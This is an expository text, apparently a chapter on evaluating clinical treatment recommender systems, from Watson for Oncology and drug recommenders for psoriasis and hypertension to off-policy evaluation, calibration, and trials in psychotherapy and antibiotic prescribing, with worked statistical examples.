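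In a study by Tian and colleagues, patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived for an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. But agreement fell from 77% in stage I to 48% in stage IV, and patients with advanced cancer die sooner on any treatment. The difference remained after the team adjusted for stage, but poverty or frailty could also have kept patients from getting a standard treatment and shortened their lives. More than half of the patients whose treatment didn't match had taken SOX, which earlier studies had found similarly safe and effective. Departing from Watson's advice is therefore unlikely to have nearly halved survival.

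An IBM-funded study by Suwanvecho and colleagues used a better design. It paired Watson's advice with the treatment that doctors at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok had given, and a panel of the hospital's oncologists judged the pairs without knowing which option was Watson's. Of 313 pairs, 166 were identical and the panel did not review them. Among the other 147, the panel rejected Watson's option in 75 and the doctors' option in 47. Both counts include the 28 pairs in which it rejected both options. Because the panel was blinded, it could find fault with its colleagues' choices, which an ordinary concordance study never does. However, the panel defined an acceptable treatment as one that complied with the hospital's own practices, so this study also measured agreement with local practice.

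Agreement can also be high because doctors are following the software. At a hospital in Mongolia's capital that had no cancer specialists, doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. These patients may have had the most to gain from Watson, since they would otherwise have been treated by a generalist with little training in cancer. A specialist's opinion is most useful as a training label in hospitals like this one. But near-perfect agreement there is not evidence that the advice was right, and nobody at the hospital was well placed to notice a mistake like the one with bevacizumab.

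A more useful study would test whether the software changes decisions and whether patients do better. Suwanvecho and colleagues cite a study of high-risk breast cancer in which specialists changed 5% of their decisions after using Watson, and the share of decisions that followed guidelines rose from 89% to 97%. Neither figure measures whether patients did better. In June 2017, Norden warned colleagues that a rigorous study could be embarrassing at best and could seriously damage the business, because IBM was already selling the product around the world.

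### The end of the product

By then IBM was also working with Cota, a company with a database of how real cancer patients had been treated. Norden joined Cota in August 2017, and the two companies tested a joint product meant to show doctors which treatments had worked best for particular types of patients. That November, Memorial Sloan Kettering made its own agreement with Cota to analyse the hospital's past records.

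In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for more than $1 billion (Ridley, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*). The buyer turned it into a company called Merative. Becker's Hospital Review's *Francisco Partners completes acquisition of IBM Watson Health's data assets* lists Merative's product lines, which do not include Watson for Oncology. They do include MarketScan, the collection of insurance claims from real patients that Stanford's consultation service had searched.

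## Drug recommenders for psoriasis and high blood pressure, and what a held-out test can score

Watson for Oncology ranked treatments by what specialists preferred. Two research systems from Dresden, Germany, rank drugs by how well they worked in similar patients, so the rankings could in principle reveal that a popular drug works badly. These systems are also harder to test, because past records cannot show how a patient would have done on a drug they did not take.

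### Psoriasis: patients who responded alike

People with psoriasis, a chronic skin disease, often try several drugs over the years. Gräßer, Beckert and colleagues (2017), in *Therapy Decision Support Based on Recommender System Methods*, used records of 1,111 consultations with 213 patients to rank 15 systemic drugs, which act on the whole body. They adapted the method online shops use to suggest products that customers with similar tastes have liked, replacing customers' ratings with patients' responses to drugs.

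The rating combines the doctor's verdict on the drug (0.25 for poor, 0.5 for moderate, 0.75 for good), the change in a severity score that runs from 0 to 72, and whether the patient had side effects. Suppose the verdict was good and the severity score fell by 10 points, which the formula converts to 0.73. Without side effects, the rating is

(0.75 + 0.73 + 0.25 × 0) / (1 + 1 + 0.25) = 0.66

With a side effect, the 0 becomes −0.25 and the rating drops to 0.63. The formula subtracts the same 0.03 for a headache as for liver damage. The team gave side effects this low weight because its main algorithm performed better with it, so part of the performance comes from changing the definition of success.

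That algorithm ignores age, weight and other illnesses. It measures how similar two patients are by correlating their responses to the drugs both have tried. This makes sense for someone with a long treatment history. But a correlation based on only two shared drugs can only be a perfect match or a perfect opposite, so short histories produce very unreliable neighbours.

To predict the response to a drug, the software takes the 100 most similar consultations and averages the drug's ratings among them, giving closer matches more weight:

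predicted rating = Σ (similarity × rating) / Σ similarity

If one neighbour has a similarity of 0.9 and a rating of 0.8, and another has a similarity of 0.3 and a rating of 0.4, the predicted rating is (0.72 + 0.12)/1.2 = 0.70. The software then ranks the drugs by predicted rating. About 15% of consultations had no earlier drug responses to compare, so for these the software used a second similarity measure based on the patient's other data.

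The combined system had a precision of 79.78% for its top three drugs. When the team instead recommended the drugs with the best average ratings to patients without a history, precision was 78.51%, so the second similarity measure added little.

The 79.78% precision that Gräßer and colleagues report seems to be the share of consultations where a drug had worked in which that drug was among the top three recommended. They define precision as the share of successes among recommended drugs that patients actually took, but they scored only those successful consultations. A recommender that put the doctor's drug in its top three 80% of the time, whether or not the drug worked, would have scored about the same.

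Gräßer, Tesch and colleagues (2021), in *A pharmaceutical therapy recommender system enabling shared decision-making*, repeated the work with 239 patients and 22 drugs, and compared several similarity measures on two scores. The prediction error is the typical gap between the predicted and actual rating of the drug the patient took. The agreement score, which again covers only drugs that worked, is 1 if the recommender ranked the drug the patient took first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and 0 otherwise.

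| How the system found similar patients | Prediction error (lower is better) | Agreement with successful choices (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Past drug responses, cosine similarity | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| Past drug responses, Euclidean distance | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| All patient data, Euclidean distance | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| All patient data, learned distance | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| No similar patients, average rating of each drug | 0.29 | 0.12 |

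Using similar patients clearly helped, although the scores varied widely between patients. The learned distance gave the best predictions. It was trained on pairs of consultations with the same drug, so that pairs with similar responses moved closer together and those with different responses moved apart. A distance trained this way can capture a feature that determines which drug works, which the Atrius distance would tend to miss because it did not take treatment into account.

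Cosine similarity had the best agreement score, but its predictions were only middling. It favours neighbours who took the same drugs as the index patient, and the software can recommend only drugs that some neighbour took. With cosine similarity, the neighbours had taken only 29% of the available drugs on average. Doctors' prescribing habits had therefore shortened the list of possible recommendations before outcomes affected the ranking, which makes it easier for the software to agree with doctors.

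### High blood pressure: 23 invented patients

Mai, Voigt and colleagues (2023), in *A drug recommender system for the treatment of hypertension*, applied the same idea to recommending the first drug for people newly diagnosed with high blood pressure. They extracted the data by hand from the records of seven general practices. Of 5,931 patients with high blood pressure, 298 met the entry criteria, and the system learned from 278 first treatments. Davidzon (2010), in *Using EMR transactional data for personalize clinical decision support*, had already described a similar program with a much larger database of 12,347 patients from a clinic at Massachusetts General Hospital, but left testing its effectiveness to further studies.

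The Dresden system searches for patients of the same sex as the index patient and within five years of their age, and found 28 on average. (One passage of the article also includes body mass index in the search.) For each drug group, the system calculates the share of these patients whose blood pressure reached the target of 140/90, then ranks the groups by that share. Rules taken from a guideline and from drug information can then remove contraindicated drugs.

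Twenty-eight patients spread over five drug groups leave an average of five or six per group. If only one patient took a particular drug and it worked, that drug scores 100% and goes to the top of the list.

The team had no held-out outcomes. It wrote 23 fictional cases, asked five experienced general practitioners to choose one drug group for each, and counted how often their choices were among the system's top recommendations. The last row of the table shows the score expected from random picks among the five drug groups.

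| | First choice | Top two | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar patients, with contraindication rules | 18% | 80% | 96% |
| Similar patients, without the rules | 18% | 60% | 80% |
| All patients, with the rules | 1% | 16% | 45% |
| Random picks | 20% | 40% | 60% |

Three random picks would match the doctors' choice 60% of the time, so the 96% is less impressive than it sounds. The system's first choice matched no more often than a random one, and it usually ranked the doctors' favourite second. Mai and colleagues suggest that cost influenced the doctors, since ACE inhibitors were by far the cheapest option and the system doesn't account for price. The drug ranked first may have been better than the doctors' choice, or it may have ranked first by chance, based on two or three patients. This test can't show which, because the invented patients, like Watson's training cases, have no outcomes.

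### The outcome that nobody observes

Real patients would only partly solve the problem, because each patient's outcome on the drug they didn't take would still be missing. Researchers call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* that, because of it, developers cannot use held-out data to directly test a treatment's effect on an individual.

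A tempting way around this is to compare patients who happened to receive the recommended drug with patients who received another one. Suppose that a recommender agrees with the doctor in 400 of 1,000 held-out cases, and that 280 of these patients (70%) do well. In the other 600 cases, where it would have chosen differently, 300 patients (50%) do well. This looks like strong evidence for following the advice, until the cases are split by severity:

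| | Recommender and doctor agree | They disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Mild disease | 240 of 300 do well (80%) | 120 of 150 do well (80%) |
| Severe disease | 40 of 100 do well (40%) | 180 of 450 do well (40%) |
| All cases | 280 of 400 do well (70%) | 300 of 600 do well (50%) |

The 20-point gap disappears because the recommender mostly agreed with doctors about mild cases, which tend to do well anyway. Gutman and colleagues made the same comparison in hospital patients and found that kidney function recovered better when the doctor's treatment matched the software's advice. That finding alone would be weak evidence that the advice was good, but they also used better methods.

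Even if a gap remained after the split, it would not show whether patients would have done better on the recommended drugs, because the data record only how the 600 patients in the disagreements did on the doctor's drug. Anywhere from none to all of those 600 might have done well on the recommended drug. If every patient had received the recommended drug, the overall success rate could therefore have been anywhere from 28% (280/1,000) to 88% (880/1,000), compared with the 58% the doctors achieved.

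The doctors' own success rate always falls inside a range calculated this way, because their successes include every success in the agreed cases and at most one for each disagreement. Without further assumptions, past records therefore cannot prove that a recommender is better than current care, but a randomised test can. *Nonparametric Bounds for Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Treatment Rules* (2025) develops bounds on the value of treatment rules without assuming that the record contains every confounder.

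### Weighting the cases where they agree

To get a single estimate instead of a wide range, researchers must assume that the record includes everything that affected both the choice of drug and the outcome. They can then use propensity scores. The quantity they want is the recommender's value, which is the average outcome if every patient received the recommended treatment. Estimating it from patients whom doctors treated in their own way is called off-policy evaluation. The inverse-propensity estimate is

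V = (1/n) × Σ [ 1(Aᵢ = π(Xᵢ)) × Yᵢ / e(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) ]

For patient i, Xᵢ is the recorded description, Aᵢ is the treatment received and π(Xᵢ) is the treatment recommended. The term 1(Aᵢ = π(Xᵢ)) equals 1 if the two treatments match and 0 if they don't. Yᵢ is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one, and e(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) is the probability that a patient with that description receives that treatment. The formula uses only the cases where the doctor gave the recommended treatment, and gives more weight to those where the doctor was unlikely to give it.

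In the example, doctors gave the recommended drug to 300 of 450 mild patients, a probability of 2/3, so each of those 300 counts as 1.5 people. They gave it to 100 of 550 severe patients, a probability of 2/11, so each of those 100 counts as 5.5 people. Treatment succeeded in 240 of the 300 and 40 of the 100, so the weighted number of successes is 240 × 1.5 + 40 × 5.5 = 580, and the estimated value is 580/1,000, or 58%. This equals the doctors' rate, so the recommender offers no improvement.

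If nobody recorded severity, the probability of receiving the recommended drug appears to be 400/1,000 for everyone, so each matching patient counts as 2.5 people. The estimate is then 280 × 2.5/1,000 = 70%, which makes a useless recommender look 12 points better than the doctors.

Poor overlap causes a different failure. Suppose that doctors gave the recommended drug to only 5 of the 550 severe patients, instead of 100. Each of the five now stands for 110 people, and one more success among them raises the estimate by 11 points. A common way to express the loss is the effective sample size:

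(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The original 400 matching patients provide about as much information as 270 equally weighted ones. A group of 305 matching patients that includes only five severe ones provides about as much as 16.

If no severe patient received the recommended drug, the formula still produces a number. The mild patients contribute 360 weighted successes and the severe ones contribute none, so dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of 36%. Many analysts divide by the total weight instead, which gives 80%, but that figure describes only the mild patients. Neither figure is a fair estimate for the whole group, and the output includes no warning of this.

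A doubly robust estimate reduces some of these problems. It uses an outcome model to predict how each patient would do on the recommended treatment, then uses the weighted cases to correct that model's errors. The estimate is sound in large samples if the record contains every confounder and either the outcome model or the propensity model is right.

Gutman and colleagues compared the doubly robust and inverse-propensity estimates by giving real patients invented outcomes, so that they knew the true values. Lower values were better. One way of combining several models had a true value of −0.339. Its doubly robust estimate was close, at −0.372, but its inverse-propensity estimate was −0.795, which is better than the best possible policy's score of −0.524.

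### Confounders that nobody recorded

No calculation on the records can confirm that they contain every confounder. *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Estimation Under Hidden Confounders* (2025) proposes using outcomes from randomised trials to help correct for missing confounders. A missing confounder also makes overlap uncertain. If frailty is not recorded, for example, the records may show that half of severe patients received each drug even though every frail patient received drug B. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap under Simultaneous Violations of Unconfoundedness* (2025) points out that nobody can verify overlap on a characteristic that is not in the data.

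In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst assumes a limit on how much an unrecorded factor could have affected the choice of treatment and works out the range of answers that the limit allows. This is a compromise between assuming that no such factor exists and making no assumption about it. In the example, suppose that frailty could at most double or halve a patient's odds of getting the recommended drug, relative to other patients of the same severity. Each mild patient's weight could then be anything from 1.25 to 2, and each severe patient's anything from 3.25 to 10, provided that the weights still add up to 450 for the mild patients and 550 for the severe ones. The estimate of 58% becomes a range from 46% to 73%, which is much narrower than 28% to 88% but still includes both a clear improvement and a clear loss.

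Choosing the limit takes judgement, and clinicians can help by comparing the limit with the influence of known factors. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against trusting an evaluation with a wide range until someone has collected the missing data.

### A worked test in heart failure

Gutman and colleagues tried these methods on patients hospitalised with acute heart failure whose kidneys had begun to fail. Diuretics relieve the build-up of fluid but can leave the kidneys short of blood. No clear guideline exists, so doctors treat similar patients differently, which provides overlap. The decision point was the first blood test showing that creatinine had risen by more than 0.3 milligrams per decilitre since admission. The software could recommend lowering the diuretic dose, or keeping or raising it. The study measured success as the share of the creatinine rise that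 had reversed by the last test within a week.

The data covered 2,157 hospital stays at one medical centre between 2004 and 2015, and the team held out 530 of them for testing. Doctors on the team said that the hospital's records documented every factor that affected their decisions. This is a stronger basis than most studies have, though it covers only factors that the doctors were aware of. The table shows some of the doubly robust estimates:

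| Policy | Estimated recovery of kidney function |
|---|---|
| Doctors' actual decisions | 22.1% |
| Keep or raise every patient's dose | 13.4% |
| Lower every patient's dose | 37.6% |
| Best personalised model (ridge regression) | 45.8% |
| Second-best personalised model (XGBoost) | 40.9% |
| Worst personalised model (BART) | 20.2% |

The team resampled the test patients 10,000 times, and the ridge model did better than the doctors in 9,972 of the samples. It beat the simple rule of lowering everyone's dose in only 8,058, which is not enough to establish that personalising the advice helped. Every such comparison should therefore include a simple rule. The gap between the best and worst models also matters, because all of them learned from the same patients. Choosing the winner by its test-set score overstates its value, just as choosing the best of many drugs does.

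The order changed again when the outcome was readmission with heart failure within 30 days. Lowering everyone's dose and using the ridge model were both worse than current care, by about the same amount, while XGBoost was better. Gutman and colleagues caution that some patients may have died before they could be readmitted, which would distort this comparison.

The software gave no advice for patients who nearly always got the same treatment. In the test set, 461 of the 530 patients fell within the region of overlap, and the team assumed that doctors would go on treating the other 69 as before. The team then allowed for an unrecorded factor that could shift the odds of treatment by about 10%. Even this small allowance made the better dose uncertain for 139 of the 461, or around 30%. The figures in the table still include advice for these 139 patients.

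### Splitting by patient, date and hospital

All these estimates need held-out data, and different ways of holding data out detect different faults.

Splitting by patient puts all of a person's visits in either the training set or the test set, so the test shows whether a system works for new patients. Without this, the system can score well by recognising patients from the training set, as could happen with the repeated decision points at Atrius. Gräßer, Tesch and colleagues held out each patient in turn and built the system on everyone else. They also chose the number of neighbours using only the remaining patients, because tuning a system on the test patients is another form of leakage.

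The 2017 psoriasis study excluded the same patient's earlier consultations from the neighbours but does not report whether it also excluded later ones. A later consultation lists the patient's past drugs and how well they worked, so it can contain the outcome the system is supposed to predict.

Splitting by date means building the system on older records and testing it on newer ones. This detects dataset shift over time, such as new drugs, revised guidelines or a change in how doctors record side effects. A random split hides these changes by mixing old and new cases in both sets. For the heart failure data, developers could build a system on stays up to 2012 and test it on stays from 2013 to 2015. They should also leave out any outcome that was not yet known on the cut-off date. If success takes a year to measure, a system built at the end of 2012 can use only treatments that started by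 the end of 2011.

Splitting the data by hospital shows whether the system depends on local patients, habits or record-keeping. A recommender may learn that a certain test predicts a poor outcome because one hospital orders it only for very sick patients, and then fail where doctors order it for everyone. Mai and colleagues had data from seven practices and could have held out one practice at a time for testing, although each would have supplied only about 40 patients.

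The most demanding test uses new patients, at a new hospital, from a later period. If a system fails it, the separate splits can help show why. But none of these tests reliably detects an unrecorded confounder, which can distort both the training and test data, as it could both databases in Stanford's comparisons.

### Ranking patients and getting the numbers right

A held-out test can score both the discrimination and the calibration of a model's predictions. Discrimination is how well the predictions separate patients who have the outcome from those who don't, and it depends only on how the predictions rank patients. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs. If one model correctly predicts risks of 10%, 20% and 30% for three groups of patients, and another predicts 30%, 60% and 90% for the same groups, the two discriminate equally well,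 but the second overstates every risk threefold.

Discrimination can improve while calibration, the match between predicted and observed risk, gets worse. *A New Trained Supervised Method for Calculating Patient Similarity*, from August 2026, tests a version of cosine similarity that gives more weight to features that predict the outcome. For each index patient, the software fits a separate model to the most similar people. In simulated data where about 10% of people had the outcome, the new measure raised a discrimination score from 0.633 to 0.776, where 1 is perfect. However, the average gap between predicted and observed risk grew from 2.9 to 5.7 percentage points.

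The calibration error roughly doubled, and 5.7 points is a lot when the average risk is about 10%, although the abstract calls the loss of calibration slight. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each prediction and what happened, still improved from 0.064 to 0.059, so reporting only this combined score would have hidden the loss. In simulated data where half of the people had the outcome, both discrimination and calibration improved. In real intensive care records, used to predict death in hospital, discrimination rose only from 0.456 to 0.465 and calibration hardly changed.

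Calibration is especially important for a recommender because the recommender compares two predictions for the same patient. Suppose drug A would work in 60% of patients like this one and drug B in 55%, but the model overstates every prediction for drug B by 6 points. It will recommend drug B, even if it perfectly ranks the patients on each drug by how likely they are to respond. Gutman and colleagues warn that a model with more accurate outcome predictions can still give worse estimates of treatment effects. They suggest grouping patients by predicted benefit and checking whether it matches the estimated benefit in each group, though this check also assumes that the record contains every confounder.

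In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, the current reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) ask for much of this information. Their 27-item checklist replaces the 2015 version and applies to both conventional statistics and machine learning. They say the data used to evaluate a model should share no patients with the data used to train or tune it, and should represent the people for whom the model is intended. They define evaluation as covering discrimination, calibration and clinical usefulness, and recommend showing calibration as a graph of predicted against observed outcomes. They avoid calling any model "validated" because good results in one setting do not guarantee good results in another.

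The two psoriasis studies reported prediction error and ranking but not calibration, and the blood pressure study could report neither prediction error nor calibration because its test patients had no recorded outcomes. But TRIPOD+AI is a guideline for reporting predictions, so a developer could follow it fully without estimating what would happen if doctors took the advice. A report on a treatment recommender should also compare the recommender's estimated value with that of current care and of the best simple rule. It should give the effective sample size, the share of patients for whom the recommender gives no advice, and how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to reverse the result.

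## Psychotherapy in Trier and antibiotics in London, tested on current patients

The gains estimated for Atrius Health and in the Dutch repeat came from past records alone. Two other research groups compared their systems with current care. At the University of Trier in Germany, psychotherapists received advice based on similar past patients, and a randomised trial compared patients whose therapist had this advice with patients whose therapist did not. At Imperial College London, a team compared the antibiotics its software recommended with those hospital doctors prescribed.

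### Choosing a strategy for the first ten sessions

The Trier Treatment Navigator recommends treatment strategies to therapists at a university clinic that offers cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that aims to change patients' thoughts and habits. For the first ten sessions, it suggests a problem-solving strategy, a motivation-oriented strategy or a mixture of the two. Therapists can reject its suggestion.

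The method resembles one used in avalanche forecasting, where forecasters look up past days with similar conditions. The trial's protocol, *Randomized controlled trial to evaluate the effects of personalized prediction and adaptation* (Lutz, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2017), describes an earlier study that used the method to predict how each of 618 outpatients would respond to two versions of therapy. On average the two versions did not differ significantly, and the predictions differed by a clinically meaningful amount for only about a third of patients, so a recommender has little to offer the rest.

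The Navigator draws on an archive of 1,234 people whom the clinic has already treated. As Lutz, Schaffrath and colleagues explain in *Precision Mental Health and Data-Informed Decision Support in Psychological Therapy* (2023), it compares patients on characteristics that correlated with improvement in the past, and finds the closest matches who received each strategy. It then calculates an effect size for each strategy, which in studies like this usually means

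(average distress before − average distress after) / standard deviation of distress before

The clinic measures distress with an 11-question checklist scored from 1 to 4. If the average score of matched patients who had problem-solving fell from 2.4 to 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6, the effect size is 1.0. If the average for those who had the motivation-oriented strategy fell from 2.4 to 1.95, with the same standard deviation, the effect size is 0.75, and the software would favour problem-solving.

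A gap of that size could easily be due to chance, because with 30 matches per strategy the standard error of the difference is roughly √(2/30), or 0.26, as large as the gap itself. The choice of characteristics also has the same weakness as the learned distance at Atrius, because a characteristic that predicts improvement in general may not help to choose between strategies.

The strategy labels are a more serious concern because they come from therapists' reports on their sessions, so they describe what happened during treatment and not a decision made at the start. A patient who improves quickly may let the therapist move on to problem-solving, while one who keeps missing appointments may need weeks of work on motivation. Problem-solving would then look more effective than it is, because patients who were already improving were more likely to receive it. The clinic films every session,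 so independent raters could have labelled the strategies from the first session or two without knowing the patients' outcomes.

The display shows the therapist the ten closest past cases and the names of the colleagues who treated them, a feature better than anything in the systems covered so far. A colleague may remember details that no questionnaire recorded, such as why a strategy worked or that the patient had just left a violent partner.

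### What the trial randomised

*Prospective evaluation of a clinical decision support system in psychological therapy* (Lutz, Deisenhofer and colleagues, 2021) reports results for 538 patients. Therapists had access to the Navigator for 335 of them and not for the other 203. Each therapist treated patients in both groups, so a few unusually good therapists could not skew the result by all being in one group.

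The group sizes don't quite match the reported allocation. *Why do patients go off track?* (Schilling, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes it as two to one, which would give about 359 patients and 179. Chance alone would produce a departure this large only about 3% of the time. One possible explanation is that some patients were excluded after randomisation, since the protocol admitted only people who attended at least three sessions, which nobody could know in advance. If access to the Navigator affected who dropped out early, excluding those patients would bias the comparison.

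Besides a suggested strategy, therapists with access saw an estimate of the patient's risk of dropping out, a graph of distress after every session, and warnings with suggested exercises when treatment was going badly. From the sixth session, the software compares the patient's distress with the course expected from the most similar archived cases, and warns the therapist if distress rises above the upper limit of a 90% confidence interval. Schilling and colleagues explain that the software uses only past patients who improved. The expected course therefore shows what successful treatment looks like in similar people, and is not a forecast for this patient. Warnings may be very common. In an earlier study that the protocol cites, about 49% of patients set off at least one in their first eight sessions.

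The randomised comparison found no overall effect of the feedback on outcomes, but the trial was too small to reliably detect the benefit such feedback usually has. With groups of 335 and 203 patients, the standard error of the effect size is about 0.09, so the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was 0.25 or larger. Recent meta-analyses put the average benefit of giving therapists feedback on progress at 0.14 to 0.15. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 would take nearly 700 patients in each group, or somewhat fewer if the analysis adjusts for patients' initial distress.

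Feedback did seem to help patients whose therapists rated it as useful. But therapists gave these ratings after each patient's treatment had ended, when they knew the outcome. A therapist whose patient recovered may well remember the graphs as useful.

Therapists seem to have taken little notice of the suggested strategies, so the trial could not have shown much benefit from them in any case. Deisenhofer, Barkham and colleagues (2023) write in *Implementing precision methods in personalizing psychological therapies* that clinicians in one of the first prospective studies of such a system used the recommended strategy no more often than clinicians who had not seen the recommendation. They don't name the study, but they cite a chapter by Lutz and others, and the description fits the Trier trial. The suggested explanation is that the graphs, effect sizes and brief descriptions were not concrete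 enough for therapists to act on in a session.

### Patients whose therapists followed the advice

The trial's abstract gives more prominence to another result. Patients did better, by an effect size of about 0.3, when therapists used the recommended strategy in the first ten sessions. An effect of that size would be worth having, as it means that the average patient whose therapist used the strategy did better than about 62% of the other patients.

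However, the trial randomised only whether a patient's therapist could see the advice. Therapists and patients decided between them whether to follow it, for reasons that may also affect recovery. The comparison is therefore observational, even though the data come from a randomised trial.

As with the drug recommender that mostly agreed with doctors about mild cases, the mix of patients can create a gap even if the strategy makes no difference. Suppose that patients who are easy to treat improve by 10 points on some scale and difficult patients improve by 4. The software mostly recommends problem-solving, which therapists manage more often with the easy patients. In a group of 200, the results would look like this:

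| | Advice followed | Advice not followed | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to treat | 80 patients, 10 points | 20 patients, 10 points | 100 patients, 10 points |
| Difficult to treat | 40 patients, 4 points | 60 patients, 4 points | 100 patients, 4 points |
| Average improvement | 8.0 points | 5.5 points | 7.0 points |

Patients whose therapists followed the advice improved by 2.5 points more than those whose therapists did not, an effect size of 0.31 if the standard deviation is 8 points. If therapists in the control group happened to choose the recommended strategy equally often, that group would show the same gap, and both groups would improve by 7.0 points on average. The Trier results fit this pattern, with no overall effect but a difference of 0.3 between patients who got the recommended strategy and those who did not.

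The same pattern could also arise if the recommendations were right and therapists ignored them. The trial cannot tell these explanations apart. Statisticians can sometimes recover the effect of following advice from a randomised trial by using only the difference that randomisation created:

effect of following the advice = difference in average outcome between the groups / difference in how often the groups followed it

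For instance, if access raised the share of patients on the recommended strategy from 40% to 60%, and outcomes improved by 0.06 standard deviations, the effect of following the recommendation would be 0.06/0.20 = 0.3 standard deviations. The calculation fails in Trier because therapists in the two groups followed the advice about equally often, so the denominator is close to zero. It also assumes that access affects patients only through the choice of strategy, which is untrue when the same therapists received warnings and progress graphs.

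Related systems suggest that comparisons of this kind flatter the software. Lutz and colleagues collected four models that recommend one type of psychotherapy over another, each scored by how much better patients did if they had happened to receive the recommended one:

| Choice | Patients used for the test | Effect size (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Two therapies for trauma, UK | 317, also used to build the model | 0.40 (0.13 to 0.67) |
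| Three therapies for trauma, Netherlands | 149, also used to build the model | 0.47 (0.13 to 0.82) |
| Cognitive behavioural or psychodynamic therapy, Germany | 413, held out | 0.09 (−0.11 to 0.28) |
| Cognitive behavioural or person-centred therapy, UK | 255, from a separate service | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.43) |

The effect was much smaller in new patients. In the two tests that used them, it rose to 0.33 and 0.38 among those for whom the model had predicted the largest difference between therapies. This is encouraging and fits the earlier finding that only some patients have much to gain from the choice. But both tests compared patients who did and did not receive the recommended therapy without randomising them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

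Randomised trials of other ways to personalise psychotherapy have found benefits. Deisenhofer and colleagues describe one with 951 patients, in which an algorithm chose between low-intensity and high-intensity treatment. Of the patients it allocated, 52.3% had a reliable and clinically significant improvement, compared with 45.1% under the usual allocation, or about one extra patient in every 14. The advice in that trial changed which treatment patients got, while the Navigator's suggested strategies apparently did not.

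### Imperial's antibiotic software

Doctors often have to prescribe an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the infection. A broad-spectrum drug kills many kinds of bacteria and is more likely to work, but heavy use encourages resistance. A narrow-spectrum drug contributes less to resistance but is more likely to fail against the bacterium responsible.

Imperial's software uses case-based reasoning. In *Case-based reasoning for individualized antimicrobial selection*, Rawson, Hernandez and colleagues define this as artificial intelligence that works by remembering similar cases already solved. In the textbook version, the software retrieves the closest past cases and reuses their solution, a person revises that solution if it doesn't fit, and the software retains the new case for next time. Revision is essential if, for example, the most similar past patient recovered on amoxicillin,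 a type of penicillin, and the new patient is allergic to penicillin.

A case-based reasoning system can copy a prescription from a single good match without comparing treatments, so it can work with a small library of past cases. A recommender that estimates the success rate of each drug needs a group of similar patients on each one. The quality of what a case-based system copies depends on the standard for calling a past case "solved". If every prescription that a doctor wrote counts as a solution, the software reproduces prescribing habits. Retaining new cases can also entrench old advice, because an antibiotic that worked for a similar patient five years ago may fail today if local bacteria have become resistant.

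Rawson, Hernandez and colleagues compared the software's recommendations with doctors' decisions in *A Real-world Evaluation of a Case-based Reasoning Algorithm to Support Antimicrobial Prescribing* (2021). One group of patients had laboratory-confirmed *Escherichia coli* bloodstream infections, and the other was ward patients with a range of possible infections. The software's recommendations were appropriate and significantly narrower in spectrum than the doctors' choices, according to Healio's *Algorithm offers narrower-spectrum antibiotic recommendations than those of clinical practice* (2020).

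Advice about antibiotics is easier to test than advice about psychotherapy, because a laboratory can grow a patient's bacteria and test several drugs on them at once. This can show whether a drug the patient never took would have killed the bacteria. Researchers then have part of the outcome that is normally missing for treatments not given, and can score the software's advice by something other than agreement with doctors.

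It works best when the laboratory has identified the bacterium, but selecting patients that way creates a problem of its own. The doctor who writes the first prescription doesn't yet know that the infection is *E. coli*. Imagine 100 patients with suspected bloodstream infections, of whom 40 turn out to have it:

| | Narrow drug would work | Broad drug would work |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 36 of 40 (90%) | 38 of 40 (95%) |
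| Other bacteria | 30 of 60 (50%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| All patients | 66 of 100 | 92 of 100 |

In a study of only the 40 confirmed cases, the narrow drug would look almost as good as the broad one. Among all 100 patients the doctor has to treat, the narrow drug would miss 34 infections instead of eight. Including ward patients helps guard against this error, though it is harder to judge whether a prescription is appropriate when nobody has identified the bacterium.

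The study also cannot show how patients would fare if doctors followed the software, because it compared the recommendations with the drugs doctors chose. A drug that kills bacteria in a dish may not reach an abscess, or may damage the kidneys. A doctor may also have had a good reason to choose a broader drug, for example because the patient was deteriorating fast and would not survive a wrong first guess.

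Showing that narrower advice is safe would take a large trial. If 10% of patients die with current prescribing and the true death rate with the software is the same, the trial would need nearly 1,600 patients in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of 3 percentage points or more. This assumes that doctors would reject the software if it raised the death rate by that much.

Newer antibiotic systems, most of which do not search for similar patients, have also relied heavily on simulation. *AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections*, a review from September 2026, classes three of its ten studies as retrospective simulations. In one of them, which used data from emergency patients at Stanford, the system's choices covered the bacteria about as often as the doctors' choices did (85.9% against 84.3%). The system could also have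 dropped one of the drugs in 69% of the prescriptions for a very broad two-drug combination.

*Algorithmic antibiotic decision-making in urinary tract infection using prescriber-informed prediction of treatment*, from January 2026, reports a larger gain. Its algorithm based predictions on the records of 93,906 patients and weighted them by the preferences of 49 clinicians. In a simulation, it chose a drug that was both effective and on the World Health Organization's list of preferred first choices in 75.6% of cases, compared with 11.9% for the doctors. The algorithm would have to be used on a ward to find out how many of its choices doctors would accept.

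### From silent running to a randomised trial

A hospital can find most faults in a recommender by running it silently, so that the software processes live records and stores its advice without showing it to clinicians. This catches problems that even a careful held-out test can miss. For example, a research database may file a blood culture result under the date when a nurse took the sample, although the result came back two days later. In a test on that database, the software would have the name of the bacterium at the first prescription, but on a real ward that field would still be blank. Silent running also shows how often the software finds too few similar patients, and whether its predictions are calibrated for the treatments that patients now receive.

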